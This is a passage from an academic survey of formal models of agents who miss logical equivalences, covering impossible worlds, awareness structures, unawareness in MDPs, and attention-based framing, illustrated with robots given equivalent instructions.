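Return to Lipman's box, which holds $200 or nothing depending on a far digit of √2. It does hold $200, but the agent has not computed the digit and gives a probability of 0.1 to the box being empty. (The probability and the prices here are illustrative.) There is one true state, in which the box pays $200, and one impossible state, in which it pays nothing. If the agent cares only about the average amount of money, the box is worth

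0.9 × $200 + 0.1 × $0 = $180.

When the agent is offered the box or a sure $190, it takes the $190. It takes the box instead if the box is described as "a box with $200 in it". The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, and the agent loses $10 in the first choice by not seeing this.

An observer can't infer a unique set of beliefs from the price. An agent that gives probability 0.2 to an impossible state where the box holds $100 would also price it at $180. Lipman doesn't restrict what an option pays in an impossible state, so both accounts are allowed.

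If we hold the probability of 0.1 fixed, it does lead to further predictions. The agent should prefer the box to a sure $170. If it can have the digit computed before choosing between the box and $190, it should expect $199 (0.9 × $200 + 0.1 × $190) instead of $190, so it should be willing to pay up to $9 for the computation. This last step goes beyond Lipman's model, which does not specify what an agent would prefer after learning something contradictory. But Lipman suggests inferring the cost of computation from how an agent's choices change with its options.

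Lipman suggests contracts as an application. If one party is indifferent to risk and the other dislikes it, theory predicts a contract that guarantees the cautious party the same income in every logically possible state. But when the terms are complicated, the cautious party may not see that its income is constant. It may then prefer a simpler contract that offers less protection.

### Programs with tests

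Lipman's agents respond to differently worded information. The theory of Blume and colleagues is closer to the problem of equivalent instructions, because the agent chooses between programs of the form "if t then a else b", and the wording of the test t is part of the program. The theory does not specify states and outcomes in advance. Blume and colleagues prove that if the agent's preferences between programs satisfy certain axioms, there are states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities for which the agent maximises expected utility.

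For the lung cancer experiment, they use separate tests for how many patients are alive and how many have died, and nothing in the axioms connects the two. Write "survival" for the full set of survival figures. Someone who reads those figures is then choosing between

- if survival then surgery, else a
- if survival then radiation, else a

where a is any fixed alternative. Someone who reads the mortality figures faces the same choice with "mortality" in place of "survival". In the states that the theory constructs, one test can be true without the other. Surgery can have the higher expected utility across the states where "survival" is true, and radiation across the states where "mortality" is true. A person can therefore switch treatments when the description changes and still maximise expected utility.

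If the decision maker's theory includes the premise that connects the two descriptions, and we interpret "and" and "not" in the standard way, the descriptions are true in the same states. The decision maker must then be indifferent between the corresponding programs.

That equivalence depends on a fact about life and death. To cover equivalences of pure logic, Blume and colleagues give up the standard interpretation. A state can then be any assignment of "true" or "false" to a finite list of tests, so it may be an impossible world. They illustrate this with two tests:

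- not ((not t1 and not t3) or (not t2 and not t3))
- (t1 and t2) or t3

The tests are logically equivalent, but few people would see this at a glance. Under the relaxed interpretation, an agent can prefer a program that uses one test to an otherwise identical program that uses the other, and the main theorems still hold.

Blume and colleagues also suggest a measure of how far an agent is from treating two equivalent tests alike. The measure is the probability the agent gives to states where exactly one of the tests is true. It is 0.2 for the robot that gave probability 0.2 to the impossible world at the door.

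Some kinds of sensitivity to form still violate the axioms. The agent's preference between a and b when t is true can't depend on what the program does when t is false. A robot that would rather shut the door than silence the alarm in "if the alarm is on, …, else wait" must have the same preference in "if the alarm is on, …, else recharge". The robot must also be indifferent between "if t then shut the door, else wait" and "if t then shut the door, else (if t then silence the alarm, else wait)", because it reaches the inner test only when t is false. A robot that loses track of nested instructions could easily violate this requirement. The theory therefore allows mistakes about what the tests mean, but not mistakes in following the structure of a program.

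The theory would also have fitted the opposite result in the cancer experiment, since its axioms don't determine which description should favour which treatment. Blume and colleagues mention another experiment, by Johnson and others in 1993, in which people would pay more for insurance covering hospitalisation for "any disease or accident" than for "any reason", even though the second policy pays whenever the first does. Impossible states can represent this preference too, but they don't explain why naming diseases and accidents makes a policy more attractive.

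Blume and colleagues point out that when a researcher presents a problem in words and people's choices violate expected-utility theory, the experiment has tested both whether people maximise expected utility and whether they understand the problem as the researcher does. The same applies, by inference, to tests of AI systems. A system that acts differently under two equivalent instructions may be choosing badly, or choosing well given a different understanding of the instructions.

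### Bjerring's dilemma

Open worlds allow the robot to make mistakes but put no limit on how obvious those mistakes can be. A robot could know that the alarm is on and the door is open without knowing that the alarm is on. We would like to model an agent that misses long chains of reasoning but not single obvious steps. The philosopher David Lewis wrote in a letter that he seemed to reason about subtly impossible situations while rejecting blatantly impossible ones, but didn't understand how to distinguish the two.

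In *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, Bjerring proves that every complete impossible world is blatantly inconsistent. A world is complete if, for every sentence, it contains either the sentence or its negation. It is blatantly inconsistent if it contains a contradiction, meaning a sentence together with its negation, or if one application of a basic rule of inference produces one. So, on the natural assumption that worlds are complete, there are no impossible worlds whose inconsistency takes more than one step to reveal.

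We can see how this works at the door. Suppose a complete world accepts the shut rule and rejects the silence rule. Rejecting an "if … then" sentence means accepting the "if" part and denying the "then" part, and Bjerring counts this as one step. Since the world is complete, it must also say whether the door is shut and whether the alarm is on:

- If the door is shut, there is a contradiction, because rejecting the silence rule implies in one step that the door is open.
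- If the door is open and the alarm is off, there is a contradiction, because rejecting the silence rule implies in one step that the alarm is on.
- If the door is open and the alarm is on, there is a contradiction, because the shut rule implies in one step that the door is shut.

The general proof uses the same idea. If a complete world follows the truth-table rules for "not" and "if" at every sentence, then the simple sentences it contains determine a row of the truth table in which all its other sentences are true, so the world is possible. An impossible world must therefore break one of those rules at some sentence, and finding a contradiction there takes only one step.

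If the robot leaves open only complete worlds and rules out all those with one-step contradictions, no impossible worlds remain, so it is logically omniscient, even about rules for hundreds of rooms. If it may leave open worlds with one-step contradictions, the model doesn't guarantee any logical competence. Bjerring expects similar results for stronger logics, and long division illustrates why. A complete world where 193,707,721 doesn't divide 2^67 − 1 would have to include an answer for every line of the division, and at least one of those answers would be a simple arithmetical mistake.

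### Ways round the dilemma

Bjerring thinks the most promising solution is to allow incomplete worlds, which leave some questions unanswered. In such a world, the shut rule could be true and the silence rule false, with the facts about the alarm and the door left unspecified. One step of reasoning wouldn't be enough to find the contradiction. But a world can't leave out too much. If it contains only "p and q", it leaves open whether p is true, and even a modest reasoner should be able to settle that.

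Jago (2013), in *The Problem of Rational Knowledge*, uses incomplete worlds and ranks each by the number of nodes in the smallest proof tree that shows it is inconsistent. Getting from "p and q" to p takes two nodes, and getting from "if p then q" and p to q takes three. By the same count, getting from either door rule to the other takes six. An agent rules out worlds whose inconsistency has a short enough proof, but "short enough" has no sharp boundary, just as no exact number of sweets makes a party guest greedy.

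Jago concludes that everyone who isn't logically omniscient misses some trivial consequence of what they know, but that we can never correctly say which one. His central theorem is that if something follows trivially from what an agent determinately knows, it is never determinately true that the agent fails to know it. The agent either knows it or is a borderline case of knowing it.

This explains why it sounds wrong to say "she knows that p and q, but she doesn't know that p". It is less helpful for predicting what a robot will do. If six nodes count as trivial, then a robot that determinately knows the shut rule either knows the silence rule or is a borderline case, and the theory leaves open how borderline cases behave. A developer could also find in a log that the robot accepted the shut rule and repeatedly denied the silence rule, which looks like a clear failure at an identifiable step.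 Jago describes the theory as an account of rational requirements, not of psychology, and would presumably call this robot irrational. That may be right, but the developer still needs a model that predicts how irrational robots behave.

In a 2018 proposal that Mai summarises, Bjerring and Skipper distinguish what an agent believes now from what it could believe after a little reasoning. They give the agent a set of inference rules and a number n of steps that it can easily take. Its current beliefs need not be closed under any rule, but it can come to believe any conclusion that follows from them in at most n steps. If contraposition is one of the robot's rules, the robot can infer the silence rule from the shut rule in one step, though it may not have done so yet.

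This seems to be the right way to describe the robot that never ran the check. It also suggests testing whether the robot still treats the rules differently after it has had time for n more steps. But the theorem shows only that some sequence of n steps would lead to the conclusion. The robot may spend its time on other inferences, so a persistent difference wouldn't refute the model. Mai also identifies a possible technical gap in the definition of a reasoning step. The definition requires choosing one new world from each of several sets, and it works only if those sets don't overlap, which Mai sees no guarantee of.

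Mai's logic is simpler. When an agent "realises" a sentence, it discards all the impossible worlds where that sentence isn't true. If the robot realises the silence rule, it discards the impossible world in the table and then knows both rules. However, an agent in this logic can come to know any valid formula of propositional logic by realising it once, so a tautology with forty variables takes no more steps than "p or not p". Bjerring and Skipper's logic is more complicated, but it distinguishes easy inferences from hard ones.

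Soysal models an agent's competence by constraining its algorithm instead of its worlds. Impossible worlds can be arbitrarily incomplete or contradictory. The agent treats a world as open if that world agrees with every answer its algorithm can give within a short time limit, so the agent believes a sentence exactly when the algorithm answers "yes" within that limit. To model an agent that never misses an obvious step, we require, for example, that its algorithm answer "yes" to p whenever it answers "yes" to "p and q". Bjerring's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the worlds can contain blatant contradictions without the agent believing any.

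Soysal also extends the model to actions. A baseball outfielder can run to where the ball will land without being able to say where that is, and the model can count this as belief because an "answer" may be an action. This makes the model suitable for robots, whose understanding of a goal may show only in what they do. But all its predictions come from the algorithm. Once we know which sentences get a quick "yes", we learn nothing more about the agent's beliefs from the worlds. The worlds are there to provide a unified account of content, in which learning still consists of ruling out worlds. We may be able to run and time a robot's algorithm, which is harder to do with a person's.

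### What the approach predicts

If there are no restrictions on impossible worlds, the approach fits any pattern of beliefs. For any set of sentences, however absurd, there is an impossible world where exactly those sentences are true. An agent that rules out every other world believes exactly those sentences. The approach fits any pattern of goals in the same way. We can describe a robot that obeys the shut rule on weekdays and the silence rule at weekends, but the description only repeats what we have observed.

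Impossible states can even account for departures from expected utility that have nothing to do with missing an equivalence. Under the sure-thing principle, someone who prefers a to b if t is true, and also if t is false, should prefer a to b without knowing whether t is true. Lipman shows that an agent who recognises every logical equivalence but violates this principle can still count as an expected-utility maximiser once we add suitable impossible states. So the fact that we can model an agent with impossible states is not evidence that it has missed an equivalence.

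The approach makes testable predictions when we fix the impossible worlds and their probabilities before observing the behaviour we want to explain. For example, an agent that prices Lipman's box at $180 should still choose as if it is worth that much when the alternatives change. An agent that can take n steps of inference should treat equivalent goals alike once it has taken the steps that connect them.

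When someone tells the agent that two wordings are equivalent, the difference between them is sure to disappear only if we restrict the worlds. An open world can contain "the shut rule holds if and only if the silence rule holds" and still make the shut rule true and the silence rule false. The same is true of the relaxed version of Blume and colleagues' theory, where adding an equivalence to the agent's theory requires only that the sentence stating it be true in every state. To predict that telling the robot will help, we have to assume that it can take the single step from that sentence and one rule to the other rule.

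## Awareness structures: agents that lack the concepts a goal is stated in

A robot that has never heard of lifts can't understand the clause "the lift is working or it is not". Awareness structures model this limit directly by using only possible worlds and adding a list of what the agent can think about. We could instead model the robot with impossible worlds where the clause isn't true, but that would be an odd description, because the robot doesn't doubt the clause.

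### Implicit and explicit belief

Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, proposed that an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. An awareness structure has four parts:

- a set of possible worlds
- an accessibility relation, which links each world to the worlds that the agent considers possible there
- a valuation, which determines which atomic sentences (those that contain no "and", "not" and so on) are true at each world
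- an awareness set for each world, which contains the sentences that the agent is aware of there

These parts define two kinds of belief:

An agent implicitly believes φ at w if and only if φ is true at every world accessible from w.

An agent explicitly believes φ at w if and only if it implicitly believes φ at w and φ is in its awareness set at w.

Implicit belief is the standard notion, so it is logically omniscient. Explicit belief need not be, because an awareness set contains sentences rather than sets of worlds, so it can include one sentence and leave out a logically equivalent one.

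This means hearing a tautology can change what someone does. Walker (2011), in *Unawareness with ‘possible’ possible worlds*, imagines an investor who buys shares in HSBC because it has never occurred to him that there could be a bank run. Someone then tells him that there will or will not be a run on HSBC. The message rules out no possible world, so on the standard theory it can't change his mind. But it adds bank runs to the things he can think about, and he may reasonably decide to sell.

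We can extend the definition to goals, though this is an inference. Under the extended definition, an agent implicitly wants φ if [φ] is one of the sets of worlds it wants to be in, and explicitly wants φ if it is also aware of φ. A robot that wants the parcel on the shelf also implicitly wants the version of that goal with the idle clause, because the two versions have the same content. The robot explicitly wants the version with the idle clause only if it is aware of that version.

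### Concepts or arbitrary lists

The predictions of an awareness structure depend on how we fill in the awareness sets. Walker fills them in from concepts. Each world has a list of atomic sentences that the agent is aware of, and the agent is aware of a longer sentence exactly when all its atomic parts are on the list. Halpern and Pucella note that we can understand all the standard economic models of unawareness this way.

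Concept-based awareness distinguishes the two parcel goals. If "the lift is working" isn't on the robot's list, the robot can explicitly want "the parcel is on the shelf" but not the longer version. The model doesn't predict whether a robot given the longer version will reject the whole instruction, ignore the lift clause, or ask what a lift is.

The two door rules use the same atomic sentences, "the alarm is on" and "the door is shut", so the robot is aware of both rules or neither. A robot with separate, unconnected concepts for "open" and "shut" could be aware of only one rule, but for that robot the rules aren't logically equivalent.

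A robot at the keypad that lacks the concept of a prime number can adopt only the plain instruction. But a robot that knows what primes and factors are but runs out of time while dividing is aware of both instructions, so concept-based awareness doesn't explain why it would treat them differently.

An arbitrary awareness set can separate any of these pairs. Elliott (2018) points out in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief* that Fagin and Halpern put no particular restrictions on awareness sets, so we can put one door rule in the robot's set and leave the other out. But then the set only records the behaviour we wanted to explain, as with unrestricted impossible worlds.

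Elliott finds four meanings of "awareness" in Fagin and Halpern's work: being able to entertain a possibility, consciously attending to it, having considered it in one's reasoning, and being able to derive it within a given time. An arbitrary list can represent any of them, so it doesn't tell a developer how to fix the problem. A robot whose list lacks the silence rule might need a new concept, a reminder or more time. Elliott uses only the first meaning, which is also the one that concept-based awareness fits best. (An agent can also have a concept without having it in mind, which is a different problem.)

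A list of what an agent is aware of is more informative if it is derived from something else. Lorini and Song (2022) present a logic that computes an agent's awareness from its belief base, the sentences it has stored. If a robot keeps such a store, a developer could inspect it and predict, before giving the robot any instructions, which ones it will fail to understand.

### Why standard models leave no room for unawareness

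Some economists had tried to model unawareness without awareness sets, as a kind of ignorance. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) uses a story about Sherlock Holmes's assistant, Watson, to show why this fails. A dog barks at human intruders and a cat howls at dog intruders, so Watson always notices an intruder. On a quiet night he could infer that nobody came, but he doesn't, and he still considers it possible that a human came, that a dog came, or that nobody did.

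On the quiet night, Watson doesn't know that there is a human intruder. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know this, because he thinks he might be in a state where he does know it. The same is true at every higher level, so he seems to be unaware of human intruders. But the quiet night is the only state where he seems unaware of them, and by the same test he is aware of the event containing only that state. He would therefore be aware of his own unawareness of human intruders, which makes no sense.

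Dekel and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Let an event be a set of states, and let E be any event. They assume:

- Plausibility. An agent that is unaware of E doesn't know E, and doesn't know that it doesn't know E.
- AU introspection. An agent that is unaware of E is also unaware that it is unaware of E.
- KU introspection. An agent never knows that it is unaware of E.
- Necessitation. An agent always knows the event that contains every state.

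Now suppose that at some state a robot is unaware of E, the event that the lift is working.

1. The robot is unaware that it is unaware of E. (AU introspection.)
2. So it doesn't know that it doesn't know that it is unaware of E. (From 1, by plausibility.)
3. At no state does the robot know that it is unaware of E. (KU introspection.)
4. So "the robot doesn't know that it is unaware of E" is true at every state. (From 3.)
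5. So the robot knows that it doesn't know that it is unaware of E. (From 4, by necessitation.)

Lines 2 and 5 contradict each other, so no agent that satisfies these conditions is ever unaware of anything.

Line 5 depends on closure under equivalence. The sentence in line 4 is true at the same states as "the parcel is on the shelf or it is not", so in the model an agent who knows one also knows the other. Dekel and colleagues identify two assumptions behind standard models. The first is this one, that whether an agent knows a fact depends only on the set of states where the fact is true. The second is that every state is a real possibility. Fagin and Halpern's structures avoid this result because their awareness sets distinguish sentences that are true at the same worlds.

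### Several vocabularies or partial states

Economists usually prefer to work with events, and several approaches do this without ruling out unawareness. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) replaces the single set of states with several state spaces, each with its own vocabulary. For the parcel goals, a poorer space has two states, with the parcel on the shelf or off it, and a richer space has four, which also specify whether the lift is working. A robot without the concept of a lift considers only states in the poorer space. Sentences about the lift have no truth value there, so the sentence in line 4 isn't true at every state and the proof can't continue.

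In this model, the two parcel goals are different events because one needs the richer vocabulary. The two door rules are still the same event because they are true at the same states and need the same vocabulary.

*A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024), by Wesley Holliday, points out that the model of Heifetz and colleagues, strictly speaking, violates KU introspection. "The robot knows that it is unaware of E" is true in no state, but the model represents it as an empty event tied to E's vocabulary, while the axiom requires the single impossible event. Holliday reports the reply that this keeps the spirit of the axiom, since the robot still never knows that it is unaware of E. But tying events to vocabularies also means giving up ordinary logic for events. For example, "E" and "E and (E or F)" can be different events, because F may bring in new vocabulary.

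Holliday's own model keeps the ordinary logic. Its states can leave some questions open, and more specific states refine them. In a simpler version of the Watson story, one state leaves open whether the dog barks, and two others settle it. Watson is aware of all three states if the dog barks, but only of the first if it doesn't. In that case he can't divide the first state into barking and not barking, so he is unaware of the event that the dog barks.

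Watson can never know that he is unaware of the barking, so "Watson doesn't know that he is unaware of the barking" is true at every state. That makes it the trivial event, which Watson knows. This violates plausibility, but Holliday argues that plausibility is wrong here. Knowing the trivial event doesn't require thinking about barking, just as thinking of a number doesn't require thinking of every number it could be calculated from. Unawareness becomes possible if we apply the second half of plausibility only to events E for which "the agent doesn't know E" can be false.

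Holliday treats the two parcel goals as one event. An agent is aware of an event if it is aware of, and understands, at least one sentence that expresses it. The robot without the concept of a lift can have this goal because it understands the short wording. It only fails to recognise that the long wording states a goal it already has. This description seems better than saying that the robot has been given a second goal, and it suggests an obvious remedy, which is to leave the lift out of the wording.

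Anyone who keeps closure under equivalence has to deny that awareness of "p and q" always brings awareness of q. Elliott, who also keeps it, gives an argument from Fritz and Lederman. An agent aware of p is aware of "p and not p", and therefore of "q and not q", which is equivalent. If awareness of a conjunction always brought awareness of its parts, the agent would be aware of q, whatever q is.

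Other papers change different parts of the theory. *On the state-space model of unawareness* (Rathke, 2023) revises necessitation. *Unawareness of Theorems* uses several state spaces to model otherwise rational agents that make numerical mistakes because they are unaware of a theorem. These agents are closer to the robot at the keypad, which may know what a prime is without knowing that every prime factor of 2^67 − 1 is one more than a multiple of 134.

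### Discovering what one can do

Under KU introspection, an agent can't know that it is unaware of a particular thing, but it can still suspect that it is unaware of something. In Walker's example, a novice card player named Martha correctly works out that her hand can't lose under the rules she knows, but she doesn't bet because there may be other rules.

An agent might similarly suspect that it doesn't know everything it can do. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) study this in *MDPs with Unawareness* using Markov decision processes, the usual model in reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and rewards. In their version, the agent starts out aware of only some of its actions. It also has an "explore" action, which doesn't change the state but may reveal a new action. An agent that doesn't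 suspect anything is missing has no reason to explore, so it chooses only among the actions it knows.

Whether exploring works depends on the discovery probability D(j, t), the chance that exploring a state succeeds on the t-th attempt when j actions remain to be found there and all earlier attempts have failed. It rises with t if the agent is looking for a button on a small device, because each failure leaves fewer places to look. It stays constant if the agent tries things at random, and it falls if each failure makes it more likely that there is nothing to find.

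Suppose each attempt to find a single missing action has less than a 100% chance of success. Roughly, the agent can learn to act nearly optimally if and only if

D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + … = ∞.

Halpern and colleagues illustrate the failure with one state and two actions. The agent knows one action, and knows that there is exactly one other, which pays more. If D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)², the sum is finite. The chance that the first t attempts all fail is

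(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9) … (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1)).

The chance that the first 99 attempts all fail is 50.5%, and the chance that every attempt fails never falls below half, however many are made. If instead D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1), the sum is infinite, and the chance that the first t attempts all fail is 1/(t + 1), which is 1% after 99 attempts.

If the sum grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of attempts, the agent can learn in polynomial time, but if it grows much more slowly, learning can take exponential time. Halpern and colleagues conclude that engineers should design a robot's actions by hand when discovery would take too long.

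They don't discuss how goals are worded, but we can infer one way it could matter. Equivalent goals give the same rewards, so they lead to the same decision process unless the wording changes which actions the agent is aware of at the start. Suppose the shelf is upstairs and the robot knows only how to use a long ramp. The idle clause about the lift rules out no worlds, but it may prompt the robot to consider taking the lift and so deliver the parcel sooner. A robot with the shorter goal must discover the lift by exploring, and if its probability of discovery on attempt t is 1/(t + 1)², counting from t = 1, it has an even chance of never doing so.

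### Contracts that mention half-understood concepts

A robot may not understand what a lift is even after someone mentions one. Halpern and Piermont (2018), in *Partial Awareness*, call an agent partially aware of a concept if it is aware of the concept but not of the properties that define it. Their example is someone shopping for a quantum computer after reading a magazine article. She knows that quantum computers can factor integers faster than ordinary ones and that some property distinguishes the two, but she has no idea what that property is.

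Halpern and Piermont apply this to contracts, which they treat as written objects whose outcomes depend on whether certain formulas are true. Suppose that a computer for sale has one of two quantum properties, X or Y, and the buyer wants one with X. If she understood both properties but didn't know which the computer had, she could sign a contract to buy it only if it has X. But if she is unaware of the properties, she can't write that condition. If she knows that the seller understands the difference, she can refuse to buy until the seller explains it. If she doesn't know this, she can't infer anything from the seller's silence.

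An agent who lacks the concept a goal is stated in can sometimes use a partially understood concept instead. Suppose a company sells a machine called T, which is a computer with property Y. A buyer has no concept of Y, but she knows enough about T to be sure she doesn't want one. She can sign a contract that lets her return the computer if it is a T. A contract that lets her return it if it has property Y would have the same effect, but she can't express that condition. Halpern and Piermont show that when the parties are unaware of relevant properties, contracts that mention partially understood concepts can make them better off.

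This suggests that a designer could do the same for a robot. A robot with no concept of a corrosive chemical can follow the rule "do not carry anything with a red tag", which is equivalent to "do not carry corrosive parcels" if the tags mark exactly those parcels. The equivalence is only environmental, so it fails as soon as someone tags a parcel wrongly.

### Choosing between four approaches

Halpern and Pucella compare awareness structures with algorithmic knowledge, impossible worlds and the syntactic approach, which lists the sentences an agent knows. All four are equally expressive in the sense that, for any finite set of sentences, each can describe an agent that knows exactly those sentences.

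Awareness structures can represent an agent that explicitly knows any set of sentences we choose, but they use a trick in which the agent considers no worlds possible. Every sentence, even a contradiction, is then trivially true at all the worlds the agent considers possible, so the agent implicitly knows everything. Its awareness set determines which of those sentences it knows explicitly. Impossible-worlds models do something similar by having the agent consider only an impossible world.

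If we require the agent to consider at least one genuinely possible world, these two approaches can no longer describe an agent that knows both "the alarm is on" and "the alarm is not on", because both statements would have to be true at that world. The syntactic and algorithmic approaches can still describe such an agent.

Awareness structures and impossible worlds differ more once probability is added. In an awareness structure, the probabilities belong to possible worlds, so equivalent sentences are equally probable even if the agent is unaware of one of them. With impossible worlds, equivalent sentences can have different probabilities, and the probabilities of a sentence and its negation need not add up to 1. An awareness structure therefore can't describe the agent that gave Lipman's box a 10% chance of being empty, or the robot that gave one door rule a probability of 1 and the other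 0.8.

When more than one approach would work, Halpern and Pucella recommend choosing by the source of the agent's limitation.

| Approach | What the modeller has to supply | When it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | The sentences the agent knows | We know what the agent knows, and the reason doesn't matter |
| Awareness | The sentences or concepts the agent is aware of | The agent lacks a concept |
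| Algorithmic | The agent's procedure | The agent has limited computing power and we know its procedure |
| Impossible worlds | The worlds the agent fails to rule out | The agent has the concepts but misunderstands the situation |

Awareness can also stand in for a procedure we don't know. Alice may wonder whether an eavesdropper has decrypted her message without knowing what method the eavesdropper uses. She can assign some probability to worlds where the eavesdropper is aware of the message's content and the rest to worlds where the eavesdropper isn't.

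Awareness structures work less well for modelling someone who doesn't know whether a large number is prime. She understands the question and considers both answers possible, although only one is. An awareness structure can leave "the number is prime" out of her awareness set, but this doesn't represent the situation as she sees it. A model with impossible worlds does, because it can include both answers as possibilities for her.

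Halpern and Pucella also suggest a way to choose the impossible worlds. They start with every combination of answers to the questions the agent cares about, then remove those that fail a test the agent can perform. If the questions are whether each of ten numbers is prime, there are 1,024 combinations, only one of which is logically possible. An easy test removes every combination where 3 isn't prime, and an agent with more time can remove more. The worlds that remain depend on the questions and the test, so we can work them out before we see how the agent behaves.

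## Attention and intention: agents that know of the equivalence and still treat the goals differently

An agent can understand two goals, have time to compare them, and know they are equivalent, yet still act differently depending on which one it receives. One possible reason is that each wording makes the agent think about different things. Another is that the agent intends one thing and only foresees the other.

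### Beliefs in working memory

*The Logic of Framing Effects* (Berto and Özgün, 2023) begins with a case that Blume and colleagues also discuss, in which physicians' decisions about lung cancer surgery are affected by whether they read survival or mortality figures. The physicians know what mortality is, and neither description is hard to understand. Berto and Özgün explain the effect by saying that reading about survival doesn't make the physicians think about death. They also cite a study in which more people registered early when threatened with a late fee than when promised an early discount.

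Their logic uses a distinction from cognitive psychology. Working memory holds the few items that someone is using now, and long-term memory stores everything else. Each sentence also has a topic, which is what it is about. Berto and Özgün leave open what topics are, but they make three assumptions:

- Equivalent sentences can have different topics.
- Topics can have parts, as mathematics includes arithmetic.
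- "And", "or" and "not" add no topic, so "John isn't handsome" is about John's looks, just as "John is handsome" is.

A memory cell consists of a topic and a set of worlds that the agent's information leaves open. Long-term memory combines the information and the topics of all the cells.

An agent actively believes φ if and only if φ is true at every world that the cell in working memory leaves open and the topic of φ is part of that cell's topic.

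An agent passively believes φ if and only if long-term memory meets the same two conditions.

In a small model, a robot guards a door that is the building's only fire exit, so "the door is locked" and "the fire exit is blocked" are true in the same worlds. The door is locked, and the robot has this information.

| Memory | Worlds left open | Topic | Believes "the door is locked" | Believes "the fire exit is blocked" |
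|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Locked | Security | Yes | No |
| Long-term | Locked | Security and escape | Yes | Yes |

The robot also passively believes that the two sentences are equivalent. It doesn't actively believe that the exit is blocked, because it isn't thinking about escape. If someone asks it about fire safety, a cell with that topic may become active, and the robot will then actively believe both sentences without learning anything new.

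Awareness structures give a similar result, but they make the agent logically omniscient in its implicit beliefs. In Berto and Özgün's logic, even long-term memory has gaps, because an agent can't store beliefs about topics it doesn't grasp.

Extending the model from beliefs to goals is an inference, but if we do so, it separates the two parcel goals. A robot that knows what a lift is can have the parcel in mind without having the lift in mind. But the two door rules are both about the alarm and the door, so they have the same topic, and the robot actively believes both or neither. Bjerring and Skipper object to this feature of topics in general. We can rewrite a sentence as a very complicated equivalent, using only the parts it already has and words like "and" and "not". The topic stays the same, so anyone who believes the original would have to believe the rewritten version, even if they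 could never work out that the two are equivalent.

The keypad causes a related problem. The agent actively believes every necessary truth whose topic is in its working memory. As soon as the robot wonders whether 193707721 is the smaller prime factor of 2^67 − 1, it believes that it is, without doing any division.

Berto and Özgün say they model only one kind of framing. Their logic doesn't distinguish "A and B" from "B and A", but the order of a list can matter, since someone scrolling through search results may buy the first acceptable item and never see a later one. The door rules put the same two facts in a different order, so explaining the robot's behaviour in terms of attention requires finer distinctions than topics provide.

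### Information that is available for some purposes

In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) treat the information an agent can use as dependent on the choice it faces. They describe someone stuck on a crossword clue with four blanks followed by M and T. She can spell "dreamt", and would say yes if asked whether it is an English word ending in "mt". She has the information but can't use it to fill in the blanks.

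They represent such a person with an access table, which lists types of choice situation and gives a probability function for each. The agent should maximise expected utility using the probability function listed for its situation. An agent whose table has only one row is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

An access table can lead a robot to treat the two door rules differently. Suppose the alarm is on and the door is open, so either shutting the door or silencing the alarm will satisfy the rule. A camera image in the robot's log shows a fire. The robot retrieves the image when its instruction begins with the alarm, but not when it begins with the door, and without the image it puts the chance of a fire at 10%. Shutting the door carries a penalty of 2 units. Silencing the alarm carries a penalty of 10 units if there is a fire and none otherwise.

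| Instruction | Probability of fire | Expected cost of shutting the door | Expected cost of silencing the alarm | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut rule | 1 | 2 | 10 | Shuts the door |
| Silence rule | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | Silences the alarm |

The robot's choices stay the same even if we add to both rows that it is certain the rules are equivalent. To change what it does, someone would have to remind it of the fire. Elga and Rayo hold that an agent's beliefs depend on the whole table, so they would not infer from the second row that the robot doubts there is a fire. They also mention that each row could have its own utilities, in which case the wording of a rule could change what the robot cares about as well as what it remembers.

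A table with enough rows can fit any behaviour, just as a model with unrestricted impossible worlds can. Elga and Rayo acknowledge the worry that a table might become a mere list of dispositions. They reply that the rows should be fine enough to capture the agent's rational dispositions and coarse enough to describe them systematically. For the robot, a developer should therefore be able to say in advance which features of an instruction bring up the camera image.

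### Thinking as one of the options

Elga and Rayo also use fragmentation to model an agent that sees obvious consequences but misses remote ones. A single set of credences cannot represent such an agent. If each sentence in a chain obviously entails the next, and credence never falls at an obvious step, then the last sentence gets at least as much credence as the first, however long the chain. Elga and Rayo instead require the agent to respect the rules for "and", "or" and "not" only for the sentences it is attending to at the time.

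In one example, Moriarty offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence about the weather is true. The sentence is a contradiction, equivalent to saying that it is sunny and windy but not both. Watson will take the bet if he decides at once and gives the sentence a credence above 5%. If he stops to think instead, he learns how the connectives apply to each pair of parts he attends to, and this information spreads to every row of his table. Eventually his credence falls to zero, and he declines.

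Thinking is then an option with an expected utility like any other. The robot with the silence rule expects to lose 1 unit by silencing the alarm. If it first searched its log and found out whether there was a fire, it would expect to lose only 0.2 units, since it would shut the door in the one case in ten where there was a fire. So even by the probabilities in the silence row, a search is worth up to 0.8 units.

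Deciding whether to think also takes thought, which creates a regress that Elga and Rayo leave unresolved, as others have since Savage. Their requirement on attention may also be too strict for ordinary agents. Suppose a card player is thinking about whether the next card is an ace and whether it is a heart, and assigns the right probabilities to an ace, a heart and the ace of hearts. The player must then assign a probability of exactly 16/52 to "an ace or a heart". Elga and Rayo describe their model as a simplification for this reason.

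### Intending and foreseeing

So far the agent's goals have stayed fixed while its information varied. In a different kind of case, the agent has both descriptions in mind but intends only what one of them describes. Someone goes to the dentist for a filling, knowing that it will hurt. They intend to get the filling but not to be in pain, so they will probably accept an effective anaesthetic if the dentist offers one.

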